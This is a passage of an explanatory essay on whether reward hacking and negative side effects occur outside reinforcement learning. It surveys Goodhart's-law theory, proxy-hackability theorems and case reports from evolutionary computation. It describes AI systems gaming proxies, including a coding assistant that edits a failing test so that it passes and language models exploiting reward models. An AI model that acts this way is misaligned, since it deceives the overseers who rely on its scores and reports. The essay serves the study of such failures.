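# Does reward hacking occur outside reinforcement learning? Evidence from evolutionary algorithms, genetic algorithms and large language models

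## The claim and the terms it depends on

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when a system under automated optimisation gets a high score without doing what its designer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes an example from Karl Sims's work in 1994. Sims bred simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Sims used an evolutionary algorithm, whereas most discussion of reward hacking concerns reinforcement learning (RL), a training method that makes actions more likely when reward has followed them.

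His creatures illustrate the broader claim that reward hacking and a related failure, the negative side effect, arise in evolutionary algorithms, genetic algorithms and large language models as well as in RL. How true that is depends largely on how its terms are defined, and "reinforcement learning" and "language model" are both less straightforward than they look.

### Goals, proxies and two ways to go wrong

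The *true goal* is what the designer wants achieved, whether or not anyone can measure it. Designers usually cannot measure it easily, so they use a *proxy* instead, a measurable score such as a reward, a fitness function, a suite of software tests or a judge's rating. An *evaluator*, which may be code, a learned model or a person, computes the score. The *optimiser* is the process that searches for high scores, not the robot controller, program or network that the search produces.

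Reward hacking, in these terms, is getting a high proxy score without achieving the true goal. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the problem in current systems, put the mismatch in symbols. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true objective, which nobody observes, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ the proxy. The proxy gap is

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y),$$

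and hacking occurs when optimisation shifts probability towards outputs that maximise $\tilde r$ while making $r^*$ worse. That is somewhat stricter than the verbal definition. Sims's toppling creatures probably walked no worse than their ancestors, which could not walk either; they simply collected the score without the walking. The looser definition counts them and the stricter one might not.

A negative side effect is harm that the proxy does not measure, caused while achieving the intended goal. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019), a chapter for researchers who work with evolutionary methods, distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which the goal is not achieved. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot with an evolved controller. If the designer wants a clean office and the fitness function rewards each mess cleared, a robot that keeps making and clearing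 new messes will outscore one that finishes the job and stops. This is a reward hack because the office ends up no cleaner. If the robot instead has to cross the room and knocks over an expensive vase on the way, it has done what the designer asked, but knocking over the vase is a negative side effect that the fitness function does not count.

Side effects are distinct from reward hacks only if "goal" means the narrow task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the source of Lehman's robot example, points out that a designer who formalises "perform task X" wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". On that fuller reading, breaking the vase is already a failure to achieve the goal, and every side effect becomes a kind of hack. Lehman also gives a borderline case, in which a robot scored on the dirt it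 picks up might knock over a plant to get at more dirt. The extra dirt inflates the score, which is a hack, and the ruined plant is a side effect.

Reward hacking and side effects are still worth distinguishing because different checks catch them. Someone who checks whether the task was done will find a hack, but will miss a vase that the robot broke on the way to its destination unless they also look at the rest of the room.

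### How the optimisers work

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its situation changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Nobody tells it which action was right, so it has to find out by trial and error. The reward is often delayed. A good early move in chess, for example, may be rewarded only at the end of the game. The rule that maps situations to actions is the agent's *policy*. Policy-gradient methods, one large family of algorithms, adjust the policy's numerical parameters after each batch of trials so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more probable. Another family estimates how much future reward will follow each situation or action and uses those estimates to pick actions.

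An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, varies them and retains those with higher fitness, which is the proxy. A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that encodes each candidate as a genome, traditionally a string of bits. In every generation, it computes each candidate's fitness and selects parents at random, with fitter candidates more likely to be chosen. It then usually combines pieces of two parents' genomes (recombination), changes a few bits at random (mutation), and replaces weaker candidates with the offspring. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. A genetic algorithm uses only that one number for the whole walk, so it can identify which robots were good but not which steps. RL in its traditional form assigns a reward to every time step, which lets an RL algorithm identify the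 good steps.

Genetic programming applies the same cycle to computer programs. The genome is often a tree, with operations such as addition at the branching points and inputs or constants at the tips. Recombination swaps a branch of one program for a branch of another, and mutation replaces a branch with random new code. To measure fitness, the algorithm runs the program and, for example, counts the tests it passes.

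An evolution strategy works on lists of real numbers. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed the approach in the 1960s and 1970s, and its simplest version has one parent and one mutant: the algorithm adds random noise to the parent's numbers, and the mutant takes over if it scores at least as well. A variant that suits neural networks tries many noisy copies of a parameter vector $\theta$ at once and then updates it by

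$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i .$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is a random direction, $\sigma$ the size of the noise, $F$ the fitness, $n$ the number of copies and $\alpha$ the step size. The update moves the parameters towards the copies that scored well. The sum estimates the slope of the average score. A policy-gradient method in RL also climbs an estimated slope of this kind, but usually estimates it by randomising actions rather than parameters. The difference between "evolution" and "RL" is therefore fairly small, at least for these two algorithms.

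### How a language model is made

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict text by adjusting its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in a very large collection of writing. A model with only this training is a *base model*. It can continue a document, but it has not been trained to answer requests.

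The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same training method on a much smaller collection of requests paired with good responses, written by humans or other models. The model learns to imitate these responses. No evaluator scores the model's own attempts at this stage, but if the collection includes examples of cheating, the model will learn to imitate those too.

Then there is usually RL, and Wang and colleagues sort its forms by who or what supplies the score. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and RL trains the language model to score highly with the reward model. RL from AI feedback (RLAIF) substitutes an AI judge for the people. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a programmatic check, such as unit tests for code or an answer checker for mathematics. The usual objective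 in RLHF is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

The first term is the average score that the reward model $r_\phi$ gives to the model's responses. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's output distribution $\pi_\theta$ has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before RL. A larger $\beta$ keeps the optimised model closer to the reference model.

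Some developers skip RL at this stage and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the model directly to the pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model and no trial and error. Selection can also continue after training. In *best-of-n* sampling, someone draws *n* outputs from a finished model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. A model with fixed weights can also react to feedback in its input, such as the engagement figures of its earlier posts, and shift towards outputs that score well. Hacking that develops this way is called *in-context reward hacking*.

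### Which process applied the pressure

Genetic algorithms are evolutionary algorithms, so the claim's list names one family twice. More seriously, the list mixes optimisation methods with something they produce. RL and evolution are optimisation methods, while a language model may have been trained with several such methods, very often including RL. The fact that reward hacking occurs in language models is therefore not evidence that it occurs outside RL.

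A coding assistant that cannot fix a bug might edit the failing test so that it passes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may have taught it to do that by rewarding passed tests over many thousands of attempts. It may instead have learned this from human programmers' code while learning to predict text, or from a careless demonstration during fine-tuning. The behavior might also result from selection after training, if a user ran the assistant fifty times and kept the version with the most passing tests. These causes look the same from the outside, and only someone who knows the model's history, or who has experimented on a model with a simpler history, can tell them apart. Each case therefore requires identifying the process that favored the behavior, and the system's name is seldom enough to do that.

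A similar confusion affects evolution, because "reinforcement learning" names a type of problem as well as a family of methods. The problem is to choose actions in a changing situation to collect as much reward as possible, and evolution can solve it by breeding whole policies. Lehman uses the phrase in this sense when he places his evolved cleaning robot in the "RL setting". Sims's creatures fit it too, since their networks turned sensor input into joint torques and the resulting behavior was scored. Specialists have long disagreed about whether evolutionary search over policies counts as RL. Some exclude it because it discards information about individual actions.

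The interesting question is whether the failure depends on the training method, and Sims's case involved no RL algorithm. A sceptic could use the ambiguity to classify most of evolutionary robotics as RL, but that would exclude many of the claim's best examples without answering the question. Evolution also handles problems that are not RL problems under any definition. Lehman mentions formulas for scoring borrowers' creditworthiness, which genetic programming can fit to past data. Such a formula takes no sequence of actions, but he still expects it to cause trouble, because accuracy on past data is only a proxy for lending that is efficient, lawful and fair.

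### How the idea travelled

The paper that established reward hacking as a research problem already suggested that it occurs outside RL. Amodei and colleagues, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five practical problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight (what to do when accurate evaluation takes too many resources to use often), safe exploration (how to learn without doing damage) and robustness to distributional shift (behaving sensibly in conditions unlike those of training). Under reward hacking, they cited genetic algorithms, which can return unexpected but formally correct solutions. In their example, an evolved circuit was supposed to keep time but instead worked as a radio, picking up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

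"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focuses mostly on RL agents and supervised learning, "for concreteness", but says to expect similar issues in other kinds of AI system. Its account of where hacking comes from supports this fairly well. The designer may see only part of the goal, as when a robot is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. The system may be so complicated that a bug in the scoring goes unnoticed. The score may depend on a learned model of an abstract concept, and learned models fail on some inputs. A measure that tracks the goal in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it under strong optimisation, which economists call Goodhart's law; a robot rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses could pour bleach down the drain. A score may reinforce itself, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular. Or the agent may tamper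 with the physical device that computes its reward. Several of these are described in terms of RL agents, but apart from tampering, which requires a system that can act on its surroundings, none obviously requires one. Still, the paper's only evidence from evolution is a single sentence, and it also says that some of its research problems make sense only in the context of RL.

Three years later, Lehman restated all five problems for evolution. Scalable oversight becomes the problem of combining easily computed fitness functions with occasional, more demanding assessments. Safe exploration poses an added difficulty because randomly mutating a safe controller may make it unsafe. For reward hacking, Lehman had to do little more than replace "reward" with "fitness function", and he reported that nearly everyone in his field had encountered the phenomenon.

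Popular definitions still describe reward hacking as something that happens to AI trained with RL. Read literally, they rule out reward hacking elsewhere by definition, regardless of how evolved creatures behave. Recent technical writing uses the term more broadly. Wang and colleagues build their survey around RLHF, RLAIF and RLVR, but they also list DPO beside RL among the training methods that push models to exploit a proxy's blind spots. In their account, reward hacking depends on an imperfect evaluator and strong search pressure, and RL is one source of that pressure.

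### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that reward hacking is not just an RL problem can mean quite different things. The most modest version is that hacking *occurs* outside RL. One well-documented case is enough to establish this, if it is clear that RL did not shape the system. Evolved systems easily meet that condition, unless the search used a language model trained with RL. For language models, the main difficulty is showing that RL played no part.

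The claim that reward hacking is *common* outside RL is considerably stronger than the claim that it occurs. It requires a rate of hacks per attempt, which testimony does not provide. Lehman's remark that nearly all practitioners have encountered reward hacking is informed and believable, but a researcher who has launched thousands of evolutionary runs could agree with it after seeing a single hack. He adds that experimenters tend to fix the fitness function, rerun the search and leave the failure out of the paper. The published record could therefore greatly understate how often hacking occurs, and nobody can calculate by how much from the record alone.

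The strongest version of the claim is that the choice of optimiser makes no difference, so RL, evolution and best-of-n sampling would all hack the same proxy, and to the same extent. Individual cases cannot settle this, however many there are. Testing it requires changing the optimiser while keeping the proxy, the starting point, the range of possible solutions and the amount of optimisation pressure about the same. If the pressure differs, a weak search can look safe merely because it stopped before it reached the exploit.

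Genetic algorithms and RL algorithms may exploit different loopholes, because a genetic algorithm receives one score per candidate, while an RL algorithm may receive one per action. Lehman asks, without claiming to know, whether evolutionary methods raise different kinds of safety concerns from the rest of machine learning, given that many of them do not follow a gradient and some pursue variety instead of a fixed objective.

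## Theory: why the same failure is expected from any optimiser

Several mathematical results about proxies start from a set of candidates, each with a true value and a proxy score, and describe what happens when a process favours high proxy scores. They apply whether the process is RL, a genetic algorithm or a person choosing the best of fifty drafts. The search method does affect how readily an optimiser finds candidates with high proxy scores but low true values.

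### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind this in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes them.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever an optimiser selects on a proxy that correlates imperfectly with the goal. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get tall players, some of whom play badly. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes candidates out of the range where the correlation held, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach pours it down the drain.

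*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to score length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises *adversarial* Goodhart as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy.

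The first three mechanisms require only selection on a score. The adversarial one also requires a candidate or an outsider capable of gaming the score. Whether there is one depends more on what someone is optimising (a language model, say, rather than a list of wing dimensions) than on the search method.

### The best of a hundred candidates

In a simple numerical example of regressional Goodhart, the proxy score is $U = V + E$, where true value $V$ and error $E$ are independent and normal with mean zero. Someone draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest $U$.

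Suppose first that $V$ and $E$ both have standard deviation 1. Then $U$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 100 normal draws lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5. For independent normal variables, the average true value of candidates with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,u .$$

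The fraction here is one half, so about 1.8 of the winner's 3.5 is true value. If $E$ instead has standard deviation 3, $U$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ and the winner scores about 7.9. The fraction is then one tenth, so about 0.8 of that score is true value. The worse proxy gives the winner a higher score even though its true value is lower. Selecting on $V$ itself would have given a true value of 2.5.

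*Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses the same split and calls the leftover "pure gaming". That term seems too strong for this model, because the winner had a lucky error and did not game anything.

Plant and animal breeders know this arithmetic as the breeder's equation,

$$R = h^2 S .$$

The selection differential, $S$, is how far the selected parents' average score exceeds the population's. The heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from what parents pass on. The response, $R$, is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If $V$ is the heritable part, $h^2$ equals the fraction above. The best-of-100 result is $h^2 S = 0.5 \times 3.5 \approx 1.8$.

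The equation covers other selection rules because the formula for $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u]$ holds at every score. If a rule uses only scores, averaging the formula over the selected candidates gives an average true value of $h^2$ times their average score. In the first setting, a genetic algorithm that uses truncation selection to keep the top 10 of 100 candidates gets parents with an average score of about 2.4 and an average true value of about 1.2. Best-of-n is truncation selection that keeps one candidate and stops after one generation.

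In breeding, $E$ is mostly weather and luck, which offspring do not inherit, so the breeder can detect the error from their disappointing yields. In a genetic algorithm, if the fitness function gives the same genome the same score every time, offspring inherit the error along with the true value (before mutation and recombination change anything). Average fitness then rises by the whole of $S$ while true value rises by $h^2S$, and repeating the evaluation will not expose the gap.

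The breeder's equation also describes only one generation. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated truncation selection. Each individual has a heritable genotype value and a phenotype equal to that value plus fresh noise. The individuals with the highest phenotypes reproduce, and their offspring inherit the genotype with a small random mutation. In simulations of populations as large as 100,000, allowing fewer individuals to reproduce sped up adaptation up to a threshold and slowed it beyond that. With very few parents, which individuals reproduce depends on chance, and the best genotypes die out. Talyigás and colleagues call this an instance of Goodhart's law. The genotype value still rises in their model, but more slowly than under gentler selection.

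### Why normal error wastes effort but does no damage

In the best-of-100 example, a larger search always helps a little. Drawing 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the winner's average true value from about 1.8 to about 2.7. This average grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of candidates.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show how far this extends. They represent optimisation in what they call a "mechanism agnostic" way, by looking only at candidates whose score exceeds a threshold and then raising the threshold. They also let the error depend on the true value. If $V$ and $E$ are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, then for a high threshold $u$

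$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > u] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,u .$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for cases where $V$ varies more than $E$, which guarantees a positive slope. Among the survivors, the correlation between score and true value shrinks towards zero, but true value keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

The slope is negative only if $a + c$, the covariance between the proxy and the true value, is negative. So, in the jointly normal case, selection does harm only when the proxy was negatively correlated with the true value from the start. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests that such a failure arguably should not count as reward hacking, since the score was never a reasonable proxy. Something other than normal error has to explain how a proxy that works at first can later cause damage.

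### Rare exploits

One explanation is that a few candidates have enormous errors. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every honest candidate. A search of $n$ independent candidates includes at least one exploit with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n},$$

which is 63% for 1,000 candidates and over 99.99% for 10,000. If the honest candidates follow the first normal example and an exploit has a true value of zero, the population average, the results are as follows.

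| Candidates drawn | Average true value of the top-scoring honest candidate | Chance of an exploit | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | over 99.99% | 0.0 |

A designer who uses a proxy to choose among 10 candidates and then among 100 will usually see better results from the larger search, but the same proxy is worthless for choosing among 10,000.

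The last column has a peak, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the condition for finding such a peak in best-of-n sampling. If $u$ is a candidate's percentile by proxy score, the winner's percentile has density $n u^{n-1}$. Let $r(u)$ be the true reward at each percentile. Setting the derivative of the winner's expected true reward to zero gives

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0 .$$

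In the table's example, the solution lies between 100 and 200 candidates. But applying the condition requires knowing $r(u)$, and a designer who could measure true reward at every percentile would have much less need for a proxy.

### Heavy-tailed error

The exploit example divides candidates into those that use the exploit and those that don't, but a smooth distribution of errors can have the same effect if its tail is heavy enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as $x$ grows, meaning that this probability multiplied by $e^{tx}$ grows without limit for every $t > 0$.

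Normal distributions are light-tailed. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to $U = V + E$, where $V$ is the true value and $E$ is the error. It assumes that $V$ and $E$ are independent, that $V$ has a finite mean, that $E$ meets a condition slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness, and that $V$ has a sufficiently lighter tail than $E$. Then, as the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected candidates approaches the average across all candidates. An extremely high score almost certainly comes from an extreme error, so it carries almost no information about $V$.

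They also prove the converse result that true value grows without bound as the threshold rises if $V$ has no upper limit and $E$ is independent with a tail that falls faster than any exponential (again with a slightly stronger technical condition). Both theorems concern plain selection above a threshold, so they apply outside RL. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise trace the difference between useless and harmful over-optimisation to the tail of the error.

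Kwa and colleagues separately show that the KL penalty in RLHF cannot by itself rule out reward hacking if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed. In that case, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the original model stays arbitrarily close to zero. They construct a policy whose reward exceeds some extreme value $t$ with probability $c/t$. These outcomes add about $c$ to the average reward however large $t$ is, but they become rarer as $t$ grows, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase reward and divergence together.

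There is little evidence so far on whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses generated by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result for the larger model on random sequences. They also searched for high-scoring sequences and found no rewards large enough to suggest otherwise, but the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences.

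With light tails and independent errors, true value should not fall as selection gets harder, yet over-optimisation experiments have measured falls. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence between error and value, and they show that a little dependence is enough to break the guarantee. In their example, true value $V$ is standard normal, and the error has standard deviation 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of $V$. Still, nearly all the highest scores belong to candidates with $V$ between −1 and 1, because only they have errors that can raise their scores that much, so harder selection never gets beyond that range.

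In these examples, true value returns to roughly where it started or stops improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed example with a worse outcome. True value follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of zero, and large errors tend to occur where true value is small. As the threshold rises, true value falls to its minimum, so the search gives a worse result than picking at random.

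### Goods that the proxy omits

True value can also fall without noise or outlier candidates if the proxy omits something the designer cares about that competes for the same resources as what it measures. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with $L$ attributes that all contribute to human utility, and a proxy that depends on only some of them. Utility and proxy are continuous and increase with each attribute they include. Every attribute has a lower limit, and a resource constraint prevents all the attributes from rising together.

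Their first theorem is that if optimisation of the proxy settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit there. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its limit, lowering it slightly would free resources for an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy score could then still rise, so optimisation would not have settled.

They illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four attributes. None can go below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement at first raises total utility, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four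 attributes equal 5. Further optimisation raises the proxy until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. Total utility is then about 14, lower than at the start.

Their second theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited loss. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually make it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact, for every utility level). Fully optimising any fixed incomplete proxy then brings utility down to any chosen level or below, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy. Diminishing returns and rising costs satisfy the condition, given some technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the loss occurs "regardless of the optimization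 algorithm", since their only assumption about the robot is that it keeps improving the proxy towards its maximum.

This is a theory of negative side effects. The recommender increases revenue and engagement, as its designer asked, but harms what the proxy omits. The loss also has two remedies within the model. If the robot must hold every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy agrees with utility while they stay constant, gains in the proxy are gains in utility. Designers can also revise the proxy as the world changes, provided the robot moves slowly between revisions and wastes no resources.

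Economists reached a similar conclusion about employees before anyone applied it to AI. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that agents with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on their result and treats reward hacking as inevitable for any optimised agent whose evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective. It also argues that the share of what matters covered by evaluation will shrink towards zero as agents acquire more tools. This second conclusion assumes that the dimensions of quality multiply combinatorially with the number of tools while evaluation effort grows at most linearly. That assumption is plausible, but the mathematics cannot establish it.

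### Could a better proxy avoid the problem?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe however the search proceeds. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected proxy reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

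$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi') .$$

In words, the proxy gives a higher score to a policy that is truly worse. The definition compares finished policies and assumes nothing about how an optimiser got from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues write about RL problems, but the same comparison applies to circuits, credit-scoring formulas or essays.

They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse choice of rooms higher than a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is worth more. Omissions are therefore sometimes harmless. This is consistent with Zhuang and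 Hadfield-Menell's result, because the three rooms do not compete for resources.

When the set of policies is large, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues prove this in their first theorem, which assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that neither reward is constant across the set, and that the set contains every small variation on at least one policy's action probabilities.

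We can represent each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward has a single direction of steepest increase. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the unit vectors in those directions for the true reward and the proxy. If they differ, a small step along $r_2 - r_1$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A set of policies with volume in this space always has room for such a step. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not prevent this, because that set has volume too.

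The second theorem is more encouraging, since it guarantees that any true reward on a finite set of policies has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition the original omitted, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. A genetic algorithm with fixed-length bit strings searches a finite set, so this theorem is the relevant one. But it guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and the designer's fitness function may well not be one.

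The 2026 paper also extends the impossibility result from rewards to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. On sets of policies with volume, this is essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks every policy as reality does. Both the reward problem and the simulator problem apply to evolved robot controllers when their fitness comes from a simulation.

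### From possible to likely

A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no search would ever reach them. They also mention experiments by Pan and colleagues in 2022, who built flawed rewards by hand for RL agents and found hacking in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition only to the policy that maximises the proxy and a reference policy, which comes closer to testing whether optimisation made things worse.

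The strongest recent theorem, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), concerns an agent that knows its environment and picks the exact maximum of a fixed proxy defined on outcomes, so it does not depend on any search method. Under the paper's conditions, the outcome is catastrophic unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about the true objective. Random or simple behavior is safe under the same conditions, and an agent with suitably limited capability produces valuable outcomes. The theorem does not cover objectives defined directly on actions, such as imitating human actions, so it has little bearing on a language model that has only learned to predict text.

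Real optimisers fall between random behaviour and the exact maximum, but the theory does not predict where. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the effects of Goodhart's mechanisms depend on the measure, the available choices and the environment, so not every proxy is harmful and stronger optimisation is not always worse.

The one-in-1,000 probability in the exploit example depends on how candidates are generated as well as on the proxy, and the example assumed that candidates were independent. In a genetic algorithm, candidates descend from one another. A population of 200 that runs for 50 generations also makes 10,000 evaluations, but these may all fall near one legitimate solution, or selection may reach the exploit much sooner through a series of partial exploits. An evolution strategy scores a whole neighbourhood of parameters, so it may miss a very narrow exploit.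 Random mutation might produce a program that overwrites its own test file once in billions of mutations, while a language model trained on a great deal of code could write one on its first attempt.

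## Case reports from evolutionary and genetic algorithms

The theory doesn't settle whether real searches find the exploits that a proxy allows. For evolutionary algorithms, most of the evidence is researchers' own accounts of experiments that went wrong. The largest set is the collection by Lehman and colleagues that includes Sims's falling creatures. Its organisers used digital evolution mailing lists to ask for anecdotes, received about 90 and published a selection involving more than 50 researchers. The first version (2018) has 27 anecdotes and the journal version (2020) has 32. Contributors of the selected anecdotes became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand.

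The organisers were looking for surprises, and many of those were successes. Their four categories are valid solutions that exceeded expectations, results that resemble something in biology, misspecified fitness functions, and "unintended debugging", in which a search exploits a bug in software or hardware. In the journal version, the last two categories contain 11 stories covering about 20 separate incidents, three of which concern GenProg, a tool that repairs software by genetic programming.

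### Loose measures

Sims measured his creatures' average speed over a simulated life of ten seconds. A tall body holds potential energy, and toppling turns that energy into speed. Some creatures also somersaulted, which kept them moving for longer. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began, so that falling did not raise its score.

In 2008, Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and his fix for one loophole created another. He first scored them on the maximum height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then changed the score to the maximum distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he found long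 thin poles with a few large blocks on top, which kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Lehman and colleagues don't mention any further fix.

The experimenters devised both of those measures, but established measures can fail too. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues tried to infer the composition of the ground from the echoes of controlled explosions. Their fitness function was a standard criterion in geology, based on how the waves align. The search found underground layouts with very high scores, but an expert dismissed them as absurd because they were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks. The criterion had presumably worked on layouts that a geologist might propose, which would make this a case of extremal Goodhart. Christian Gagné and colleagues had a similar result when they evolved optical systems. Their design beat earlier ones by a factor of two and met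 the formal specification, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

Biologists who evolve proteins in the laboratory have the same problem, and Lehman and colleagues quote the first rule of that field as "you get what you select for". The property these biologists want is often slow to measure, so they select for a proxy that is easier to measure and often get molecules that satisfy the proxy but not the original aim.

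### Simulator errors

Sometimes the fitness function is reasonable but the simulator's output is wrong. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that bring aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. The fitness function rewarded a quick, smooth stop with little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Some controllers applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress. The published account doesn't describe a fix, but the episode led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs in software.

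William Punch worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to buckyballs. The physicists' model of the forces between atoms supplied the fitness function. The genetic algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, and the model assigned this arrangement a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to forbid this and ran the search again, but the new results broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

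Nick Cheney and colleagues (2013) evolved soft-bodied robots for locomotion. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which were assumed to be more stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells. Their time steps were so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed those cells upwards, and the added energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

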